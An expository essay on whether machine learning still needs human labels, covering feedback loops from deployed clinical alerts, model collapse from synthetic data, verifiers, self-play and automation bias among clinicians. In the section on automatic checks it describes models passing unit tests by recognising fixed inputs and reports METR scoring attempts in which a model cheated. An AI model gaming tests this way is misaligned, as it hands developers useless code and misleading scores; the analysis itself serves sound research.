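CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, provides some evidence from actual use. The hospital introduced it in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. *From compute to care* reports that it runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to the phones that doctors and nurses carry.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues examined 100 consecutive alerts from a deployed model before deciding whether to retrain it (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). They surveyed clinicians at the time of the alerts and reviewed the patients' charts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration. Clinicians classed 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Those who agreed were more likely to take further action.

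The researchers then simulated retraining, assuming that an alert saved the patient in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The 10% assumption was closest to what they had observed. They measured the effect by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. For CHARTwatch, they estimated a loss of less than 2% at each retraining, which adds up over time. For example, if each retraining lowered the AUC by 0.015, an AUC of 0.80 would fall to 0.725 after five.

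This effect is much smaller than most of those in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, probably in part because few of the alerts changed what happened to the patient. A more successful system would contaminate its labels more. The evidence is also limited. The results come from a poster, apparently with no full paper yet, and cover 100 alerts at one hospital. The repeated retraining was simulated, although the alerts were real.

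Colacci and colleagues suggest retraining without patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. This may help, but it also removes the genuine false alarms. The next model would learn only from the flagged patients who deteriorated, and might overestimate the risk for similar patients.

The hospital could also stop retraining, but the model may then become less accurate if patients or practices change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the AUC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while that of a model retrained every week fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The unchanged model's loss over five years was about the same as the loss that three or four retrainings would cause in the CHARTwatch example. In Scotland, by contrast, a model trained on data up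 to 2014 predicted admissions just as well in 2017. Whether retraining is worth the risk seems to depend on how fast the cases change and how often people act on the model's predictions, and a hospital would have to measure both.

### How many human labels keep the cycle stable?

If people label some of the new cases without the model's help, their labels can limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a system that adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled cases to its training data in each round. They tracked bias, such as the share of people in photographs whom the model labels as women. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data. They prove that, however many rounds follow, the model's bias differs from that of the original human labels by at most

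(m + k) / m × δ.

If δ is one percentage point, the limit is two points when people label half of the new cases and five points when they label a fifth. When they label 1%, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ matters as much as the share of human labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that could show either a nurse or a doctor. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always chooses the likelier answer will label every such picture "nurse", and the next dataset will contain too many "nurse" labels. A model that answered "nurse" two-thirds of the time would keep the proportions the same, although it would often be wrong about individual pictures.

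The experiments produced both stable and unstable results. In one set of images, half showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. The model's overall accuracy improved over the same rounds because it had more data.

The other experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the human labels were female. The first model labelled 90% as female, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of new images, and 95% when people labelled half of them. Even this many human labels did not correct a model that exaggerated the pattern so strongly each time it was trained.

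The proof assumes that the human labels are independent of the model and that the model's answers do not change the cases themselves. It therefore doesn't cover outcomes that were prevented because of the model's answers. The independence assumption also means that a label doesn't count as human just because a person signed it. If radiologists sign 1,000 labels a month but merely accept the software's answer in 800 cases, only 200 labels are independent, so the multiplier is closer to five than to one.

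### When does a person break the cycle?

A reviewer stops a model's error from spreading through retraining if she disagrees with it and the developers train on her answer. Whether she has to disagree before the decision takes effect depends on what the decision changes. If a model orders an unnecessary test, a clinician can review the case a week later and say the test wasn't needed. If it sends a patient to palliative care, a later review may never establish whether the patient would otherwise have lived. The argument for keeping a human in the loop is much stronger in such cases than it was for loans or mammograms.

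Adam and colleagues warn that a clinician's opinion may be biased once she has seen a model's prediction. They recommend recording her opinion before she sees it and again immediately afterwards, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting the work. The difference between the two opinions shows how much the model influences her, and developers can leave out cases where its predictions seem unreliable.

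If the doctor accepts whatever the model predicts, p is close to 1 and the labels are about as corrupt as under full automation. The hospital has still paid for her time, and its developers may trust the labels more because a doctor approved them. Whether human review protects the data therefore depends largely on how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions.

Prevented outcomes are different, because a doctor creates the misleading label by doing her job well. Removing her would not help, since a system that started the same treatment automatically would leave the same record. Developers need to know which patients received different care because of a prediction, and Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track this. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that data from such patients may also be unsuitable for training other models.

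A hospital could get cleaner labels by withholding the model's predictions for a few randomly chosen patients. Their doctors would decide without the model, so the outcomes would reflect care it had not directly influenced. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model, withholding its warnings may put those patients at risk. The objection is strongest where the model works best, which is also where prevented outcomes distort the records most.

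## Can machine-made labels replace human ones?

Developers who retrain a model need some labels that the model has not influenced. These can come from outcomes or people, and perhaps from another machine. If a machine can supply them, a company could automate every decision, lose all its human judgement labels and still have good data for retraining. This is the strongest objection to the label argument, because machines can already supply such labels for some tasks. A computer can check thousands of programs overnight, and it can mark some answers that few people can judge.

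### Grading against written principles

One substitute is a model that grades another model's answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, described an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers.

1. Developers write a short list of principles, for example that the less harmful of two answers is better.
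2. A model answers a request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The model writes two answers to each new request, and a grader model picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. Developers use these choices to train a model that scores any answer, and the score becomes the reward in further training.

People still labelled which answers were more helpful. For harmfulness, they only had to write the principles, which the grader could apply to any number of answers.

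*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models label by written rules. The task was to record what papers on language technology report about the people who labelled their data. Twelve people recorded 26 kinds of detail for 72 labelling tasks in 41 papers, which cost about €6,300 in staff time. At least two people labelled each paper independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. The researchers then gave the same rules to six language models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.606 against the final human answers, while people scored 0.585 against each other.

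That model went on to label 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. Paying people to do this at €87.50 a task would have cost more than €230,000. The two agreement scores are not quite comparable, because the model was scored against answers that several people had already corrected. Most of the details were also facts that a paper either states or omits, such as how many people did the labelling. Still, a few thousand euros of expert work was enough to test the model before it labelled the rest.

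### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. A unit test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A test for a sorting program might give it the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and pass it only if it returns 1, 2 and 3. If developers have 1,000 programming exercises with tests, and a model writes 100 programs for each, a computer can label all 100,000 programs as right or wrong. Developers then reward the model for the programs that pass, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

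Formal proofs work in a similar way. Someone states a theorem in a language that a computer can read, and the model writes a proof in that language. A checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and the rules of logic. A specialist might need weeks to referee a long proof and could still be persuaded by a confident but faulty argument, which the checker would reject. However, the checker can't determine whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

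Both kinds of check need some human work at the start, but nobody has to judge each answer. This makes them cheaper than human labels and often more reliable.

### Self-play

In a board game, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself and get a correct label for every game. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. It began with random moves and no records of human games. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its first guess. It then learned to predict the moves it had chosen after searching and the eventual winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

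Few jobs have rules like those of Go, but researchers have extended the idea to tasks that a computer can check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both sets the tasks and solves them. It might write a short program and ask what the program will output for a given input. A computer runs the program to get the right answer, which the model then tries to work out by reasoning. The model is rewarded for correct solutions and for setting tasks that are hard but possible to learn from. It did better on coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

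AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, but the model in *Absolute Zero* had already learned from a large amount of text, much of it by people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) drops this earlier training and starts two models with random settings. One writes programs, a simple simulated computer runs them, and the other learns to predict their output. The first model earns a reward when the second makes progress. The aim is to find out whether anything learned this way carries over to natural data.

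*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play with verifiable rewards to harder tasks that take many steps. It cites work by Wilf and colleagues that combines self-play with formal verification. In all these systems, something outside the model still determines whether an answer is right.

### What happens when nothing outside the model checks the answers?

A language model learns by predicting the next word, so its training text also serves as its labels. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, text or other data that a model produced. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions one dataset for which developers had a model rephrase two trillion tokens (words or word fragments).

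If each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The model first loses rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose one of 1,000 medical reports describes a rare cancer. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new reports, each with a 0.1% chance of describing that cancer. The chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The next model's training data would then contain no examples of the cancer, so its reports would not include it either. After ten generations, the chance of losing the cancer is about 84%, whereas a condition found in 100 of the original reports would almost certainly remain.

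Two other sources of error can add to this. A model may be too simple for the data, as when someone describes two separate clusters with a single bell curve. Training may also fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data.

Shumailov and colleagues tested how training on machine-written text affects a small language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of each passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models got worse at predicting the real articles and sometimes wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

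Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, later models made more errors. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the errors stayed the same or fell.

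They also explained the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. Each round of training adds some random error. If the new data replace the old, these errors add up in full. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the training set, so it shifts the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64, times the error of the first model. The table gives approximate results from their formulas, with the first model's error set to 1.

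| Training data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 10 | 100 |
| A growing set, all of it from the latest model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

More data helps even if it is all synthetic, but the error grows without limit unless developers keep their earlier data.

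The reply has its own limits. In an experiment with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures. The language models were tiny by current standards, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories used to train them. The language-model experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a fixed set of good data, but not that people must have produced it.

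Later work supports this reading. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in networks of models that learn from one another, a model that learns only from synthetic data does not collapse if the data come from a stable source. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, though the examples that prove this are artificial.

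However, avoiding collapse is a low standard. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data.

Researchers also mean different things by collapse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from a slight rise in error to a complete loss of variety. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete all their earlier data. Schaeffer also co-wrote the reply to Shumailov, so this is not an independent assessment. He and his colleagues still take the loss of rare cases seriously, and in medicine or lending those may be the cases where a mistake matters most.

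The largest of these experiments had mixed results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds natural web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone gave notably worse results. Each model learned from synthetic data only once, so the study can't show what happens over many generations. The rephrased text also took its content from web pages, so both parts of the faster mixture depended on existing web text.

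### Does checking synthetic data solve the problem?

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They often train only on items that a person, a program or a better model has accepted. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* by training an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retraining it 40 times on its own output. The images degenerated without checking, but with it they became about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

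The model can improve because each acceptance or rejection adds a little information from outside it. But Yi and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate of the answer. Suppose the right answer is 10, the verifier's estimate is 12, and the model starts at 5. The model improves as it moves from 5 to 10, then gets worse as it continues to 12. A stricter verifier with the same estimate would change how fast the model gets there, but not where it ends up.

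A developer who stopped measuring after the early rounds would see only the improvement. To notice the reversal, they would need some labels from neither the model nor the verifier.

Strict checking can harm a model even if the verifier is never wrong. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a verifier that has access to the exact error of each synthetic answer and accepts any answer within a chosen limit. When they updated only some of the model's parameters, as developers often do to save computing power, tightening the limit at first reduced the model's error but then increased it.

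A tighter limit leaves less data to learn from and can favour cases the model already handles well. For example, if a strict check passes only 300 of 10,000 answers, and most of the 300 are to easy questions, the model learns little about the hard ones. Sheen and Zhou proved their results for linear regression, a much simpler method than a large language model, but the same trade-off could easily arise elsewhere.

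### Where machine-made labels run out

Some questions have no answer that a program can look up or calculate. Two people can agree on what a comment says and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which people's demographic backgrounds influenced how offensive they found a text. A grader model could give one consistent answer, but that would hide the disagreement, and whoever wrote the model's principles would have decided whose view counts. Human labels don't settle the question either, but they do record that people disagree.

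Written principles also leave out what experts can't put into words. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, discuss people who build their own products because their needs are so unusual that no existing product meets them. Their knowledge comes from practice with the problem, and the researchers think a system trained on text will probably struggle to replace it. Ordinary customers also often can't say what they would want from a kind of product they have never seen, so a model that learns from what people say can't learn this either.

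A model could learn some unwritten standards from examples of expert decisions. For example, a hospital could train a grader on thousands of its best radiologist's readings, even if she couldn't explain all of them. But the grader's labels would depend on her readings, and she would have to supply more when the cases changed.

Data drift affects graders too. A grader may mistake a faint streak left by a new scanner for disease. A person may make the same mistake at first, but can phone the manufacturer or order another test. Automatic checks handle drift better as long as the rules stay the same, because a unit test works on a program nobody has seen before.

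The model may also change the cases it labels. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studied applicants, such as college applicants, who adapt to a model's past decisions. Each year, the model labels the latest applicants as qualified or not, and developers train the next version on these labels and a smaller number of human ones. Because applicants have learned what gets them accepted, the model accepts more of them, and the new labels make the next version accept even more. With only 5 human labels for every 100 from the model, it tended towards accepting everyone on several datasets. The share of applicants who were actually qualified could fall at the same time.

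A model can also pass a test without doing the task. If a program's tests always use the same three inputs, a model can write code that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers. The code gets a "correct" label even though it is useless for any other input. The more developers reward models for passing tests, the more reason they have to expect such solutions.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The automatic scores could not show which figure was right, because someone first had to decide what counted as cheating and how much it mattered.

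### Human answer keys fail too

Human labels can contain errors, so they are not a safe standard for judging machine ones. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Mathematicians wrote the problems and their answers, yet Epoch's revision of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with unit tests. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, so this rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of it. On each of them, a model's correct solution could be labelled as wrong.

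A flawed test can be worse than one mistaken reviewer, because a computer repeats the error every time it runs the test. If developers also use the test for training, they teach the model to avoid correct answers that the test rejects. The errors also become harder to see as models improve. A few bad answer keys hardly affect the score of a model that fails most problems, but they may account for most of the apparent failures of a model that solves nearly everything else.

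### Has reliance on human labels fallen?

In 2020, four researchers bet on whether machine learning would rely less on human labels within five years. Mike Schaekermann and Christopher Homan predicted that it would, and Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh bet against them. The bet appeared in *The AI Bookie* (2020), the column for such bets in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

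Schaekermann and Homan expected cheap sensors to record many facts that experts now have to judge. They also thought researchers would avoid human labels because experts often disagree and many engineers dislike the awkward work of collecting them. Finally, they expected more interest in problems that people can't solve, where human judgement is of little use.

Aroyo and Paritosh replied that such passive data were already plentiful and had not replaced human labels. Search companies record huge numbers of clicks, for example, yet their demand for human ratings kept growing. They expected more demand for systems that can recognise subjective qualities such as toxicity or explain their outputs to people. They also argued that developers would need human labels to find the biases in data collected without such labels.

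The bettors agreed to measure reliance by the share of machine-learning papers that use human-labelled data to train or evaluate a model. Each year, they would draw 60 papers at random from each of three conferences: AAAI, NeurIPS and The Web Conference. One bettor from each side would read each paper, and the organisers would settle disagreements. Schaekermann and Homan would win only if the share was statistically significantly lower in 2025 than in 2020. If 60% of the 180 papers in 2020 used human labels, for instance, the 2025 share would have to be at most about 51%.

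Nobody seems to have announced a winner of the bet that Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues set out. The page describing it still gave no result in August 2026, and AAAI had listed no adjudication among its betting columns in July.

Even a clear result would reveal little about whether people must keep producing labels. A paper would count even if it trained a model entirely on machine-made labels and used human ones only for a final test, or if all its human labels were ten years old. Reuse of existing human labels is common. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 141 papers that applied machine learning in other fields, and found that 41% used existing human labels, 27% collected new ones and 27% used machine-made labels. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) estimated that only 8.8% of 9,556 papers from AAAI and NeurIPS collected original data from people, a category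 that includes more than labels.

### What do people still need experts for?

Recent examples suggest that much of the remaining expert work is setting and checking the standard that machines apply. Kunilovskaya and colleagues needed people's labels before they could trust a model to do the rest. Epoch needed mathematicians to write problems hard enough to test the best models. OpenAI had experienced software engineers review the problems for its audit of SWE-bench Verified, because running the tests could not show whether the tests themselves were faulty.

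Companies that develop products need people for other reasons. De Freitas and colleagues recommend that these companies use simulated customers to supplement surveys of real ones, and observe real people to find unstated needs. They also warn against training a model on a company's past choices between product ideas, since it would learn the selection panel's biases. They would instead train it on products' sales after launch, which replaces a judgement label with an outcome label.

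This work can require more skill than ordinary labelling. Someone who audits a test must notice when it rejects a correct solution, and someone who writes a principle must foresee how a machine might misapply it. These tasks don't require anyone to approve live decisions, but the experts must still be able to judge cases without the system's help.

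## Do people check AI suggestions, and how good are the labels they leave?

A reviewer can protect a model's training data only if she notices when the model is wrong. In experiments, people often accept a large share of wrong suggestions, and they miss some errors much more often than others.

### Bias, complacency and what drives them

Automation bias means following an automated suggestion when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she agrees with the hospital's software that a harmless shadow is cancer, and an error of omission if she overlooks a cancer that the software left unmarked. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, because a false mark at least draws her eye to where the mistake is.

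Automation complacency means checking a system less closely than the task requires, usually because the system is mostly right. A radiologist who glances at each image for two seconds is complacent even if the software makes no mistakes that day. A radiologist who studies every image carefully but is still misled by an incorrect mark from the software shows automation bias without complacency.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early experiments and found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias affected experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They argued that both problems depend on how people divide their attention. If so, telling a busy radiologist to be careful won't help much, because she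 still has the same number of images to read.

More reliable software makes the problem worse, because checks rarely find anything. Suppose each check costs the hospital $5. If the software is wrong in one case in 20, finding an error costs at least $100. If it is wrong in one case in 1,000, finding an error costs at least $5,000. The reviewer will then usually agree with the software hundreds of times before she has a reason not to. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a theoretical model by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive that a company may prefer a less reliable AI.

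Someone who sees a suggested label first tends to ask whether it is right, and considers other labels only if she decides it isn't. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) relates this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given.

People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis may have to do most of the diagnostic work herself.

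### How often do professionals follow wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image was shown with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

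Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omissions, in which ten readers from breast-screening services in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The cases included some cancers that the AI had missed.

Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025 for a third experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

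| Who received the advice | What was wrong with it | Error rate for comparison | Error rate with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong category | 20.3% (correct category suggested) | 80.2% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong category | 17.7% (correct category suggested) | 54.5% |
| Breast-screening readers | Cancer left unmarked | 29% (no AI) | 61% |
| Doctors with a chatbot | Planted errors in half the cases | 9.5% (original advice) | 23.9% across all six cases |

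The last row understates the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the recommendations in that group were unaltered. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group chose the wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the altered ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

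None of these figures is a good estimate of what happens in an ordinary clinic. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap exists because right suggestions helped the radiologists. Their suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products, and mistakes could not harm a patient. The eye-tracking study had only ten readers and a set of images chosen to contain many AI errors. Frequent errors could make people more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the experiments understate the problem. But the experiments could also overstate it, because doctors may take more care when they are responsible for a real patient than when they read a fictional case.

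Experience reduced the effect among the radiologists but did not remove it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among 20 trainee radiologists who assessed written breast-imaging cases. Those with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, though the true difference could be much smaller because there were so few trainees.

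Training did not prevent automation bias in the trial in Pakistan, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion. But every participant had taken the training course, so the results can't show whether it reduced the bias.

A later trial tested warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three with planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

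The trial tested the general figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so either could have produced the improvement. If the warnings did, the doctors were relying on other models to identify which cases to check. They would get little help with an error that all the models shared.

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. If a hospital replaced its software with a second radiologist, the first radiologist's opinion could still influence the second's.

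### Does a person improve on the AI's answer?

People accept some wrong suggestions, but suggestions also correct people's own mistakes. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists changed 128 of 500 diagnoses after seeing answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. If those 24 had all been right before, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 77% to 93%.

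Radiologists can also be good at rejecting wrong answers. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the software. The radiologists were right in 76, and in 52 of those the software had missed a fracture. But this count leaves out any wrong answers that most of the radiologists accepted.

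Some people are more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave the second opinion on a mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from AI as if it came from a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Overall, the final decisions were less accurate when AI gave the first opinion (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than a person did.

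People who are too sceptical of a good system can miss out on its benefits. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists checked children's X-rays for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI alone detected 81.7% of cases. The radiologists detected 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. However, they correctly cleared 93.0% of children without the condition when they used the AI, up from 77.1%, so they seem to have used it mainly to rule the condition out.

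*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing.

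A competent reviewer can make an AI's decisions less accurate. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects five of its ten errors but also overrules seven of its right answers. The final decisions are then right in only 88 cases. The reviewer improves on the AI only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which becomes harder as the AI gets better and there are fewer errors left to correct.

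Later studies of language models have had mixed results. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not test why they gained so little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It also cites work that suggests larger gains when doctors receive AI training or the system is designed for collaboration. Singh and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who gave too little weight to AI predictions and combined them badly with what they already knew.

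Such results are a reason for a hospital that cares only about the next decision to let a strong AI decide alone. They are a weaker reason for a developer who needs labels, because a reviewer who is right less often than the model can still be right about some of the cases it gets wrong, as long as she hasn't simply copied its answer.

### Which errors get through to the labels?

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people check AI suggestions and how good the resulting labels are. The 18 clinicians in the study, mostly senior medical students, had to find every clinical term in sets of patient notes and link it to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The task takes medical knowledge, since "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

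In one part of the study, software had already marked about three-quarters of the terms and proposed a concept for each. Some of the proposed concepts were wrong, and the clinicians corrected most of them. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong concepts unchanged. For one group, the software had also marked phrases that weren't clinical terms, such as "sister", and these clinicians kept a third of them.

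They were less good at noticing what the software had left out. The median clinician with suggestions marked 58% of the terms it had missed, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions. Only three people worked without them, so this comparison alone is weak. But Levy and colleagues also compared each person's work with their own earlier work, done without suggestions. The share of missed terms they found fell by an average of 12 percentage points among those who now had suggestions, and rose by 4 points among those who still had none.

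If a note has 100 terms and the software marks 76 of them, a clinician who sees the suggestions accepts nearly all 76 and adds about 14 of the other 24, for a total of about 90. A clinician without suggestions finds roughly 68 of the 76 and 18 of the 24, for a total of about 86. The first set of labels is more complete, but the second includes more of the terms the software missed, which are the ones a developer most needs to improve it.

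The clinicians did not realise that they had become less thorough. In exit surveys, they all said that the suggestions made it easier to find the remaining terms. One wrote of making sure to double-check for unmarked parts, but had found only 37% of such terms, down from 63% before. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found a similar lack of awareness among 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 students improved their diagnoses and 26 made theirs worse. Both groups rated AI as more influential than the other students did, so they seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether it had helped.

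In the study by Levy and colleagues, clinicians' skill had little to do with how often they accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. One clinician who had been more accurate than average in the earlier part of the study accepted 58% of the wrong concepts, while the one who accepted only 8% had been less accurate than average. A company that chose its reviewers by testing them without AI could therefore end up with people who accept most of the AI's errors.

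Reviewers also missed some kinds of error more than others. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it because the name looked right and they did not open the definition. Even when reviewers correct most errors, their checking may therefore protect the next version of a model less than the random corrections did in the simulation by Adam and colleagues.

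Marking suggestions as high or low confidence had no noticeable effect, and some clinicians admitted they paid little attention to the flags. This contrasts with the result for the traffic lights in the later ChatGPT trial. The tasks were very different, but a doctor with six cases probably has more reason to look at a warning than someone labelling hundreds of terms.

### Are assisted labels more accurate?

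The German study by Beck and colleagues produced a more favourable result. They asked 21 social-science students to label tweets as supporting Covid-19 restrictions, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally or being about something else. One group of seven worked without suggestions. A second group received suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The third group started with the same model, which the researchers then retrained on each student's answers.

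On 60 tweets with expert labels, the first group, which had no AI suggestions, was right 71% of the time. The second and third groups, which had them, were right 91% and 83% of the time. Agreement within the groups was also higher with suggestions, at 0.78 and 0.65 compared with 0.48 without them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results mostly show what happens when the suggestions are right. The 60 tweets came from the 200 that the model was trained on, and its suggestions matched the expert label for 97% of them in the second group and 94% in the third. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the group average. The model was right on only 68% of expert-labelled tweets outside its training set.

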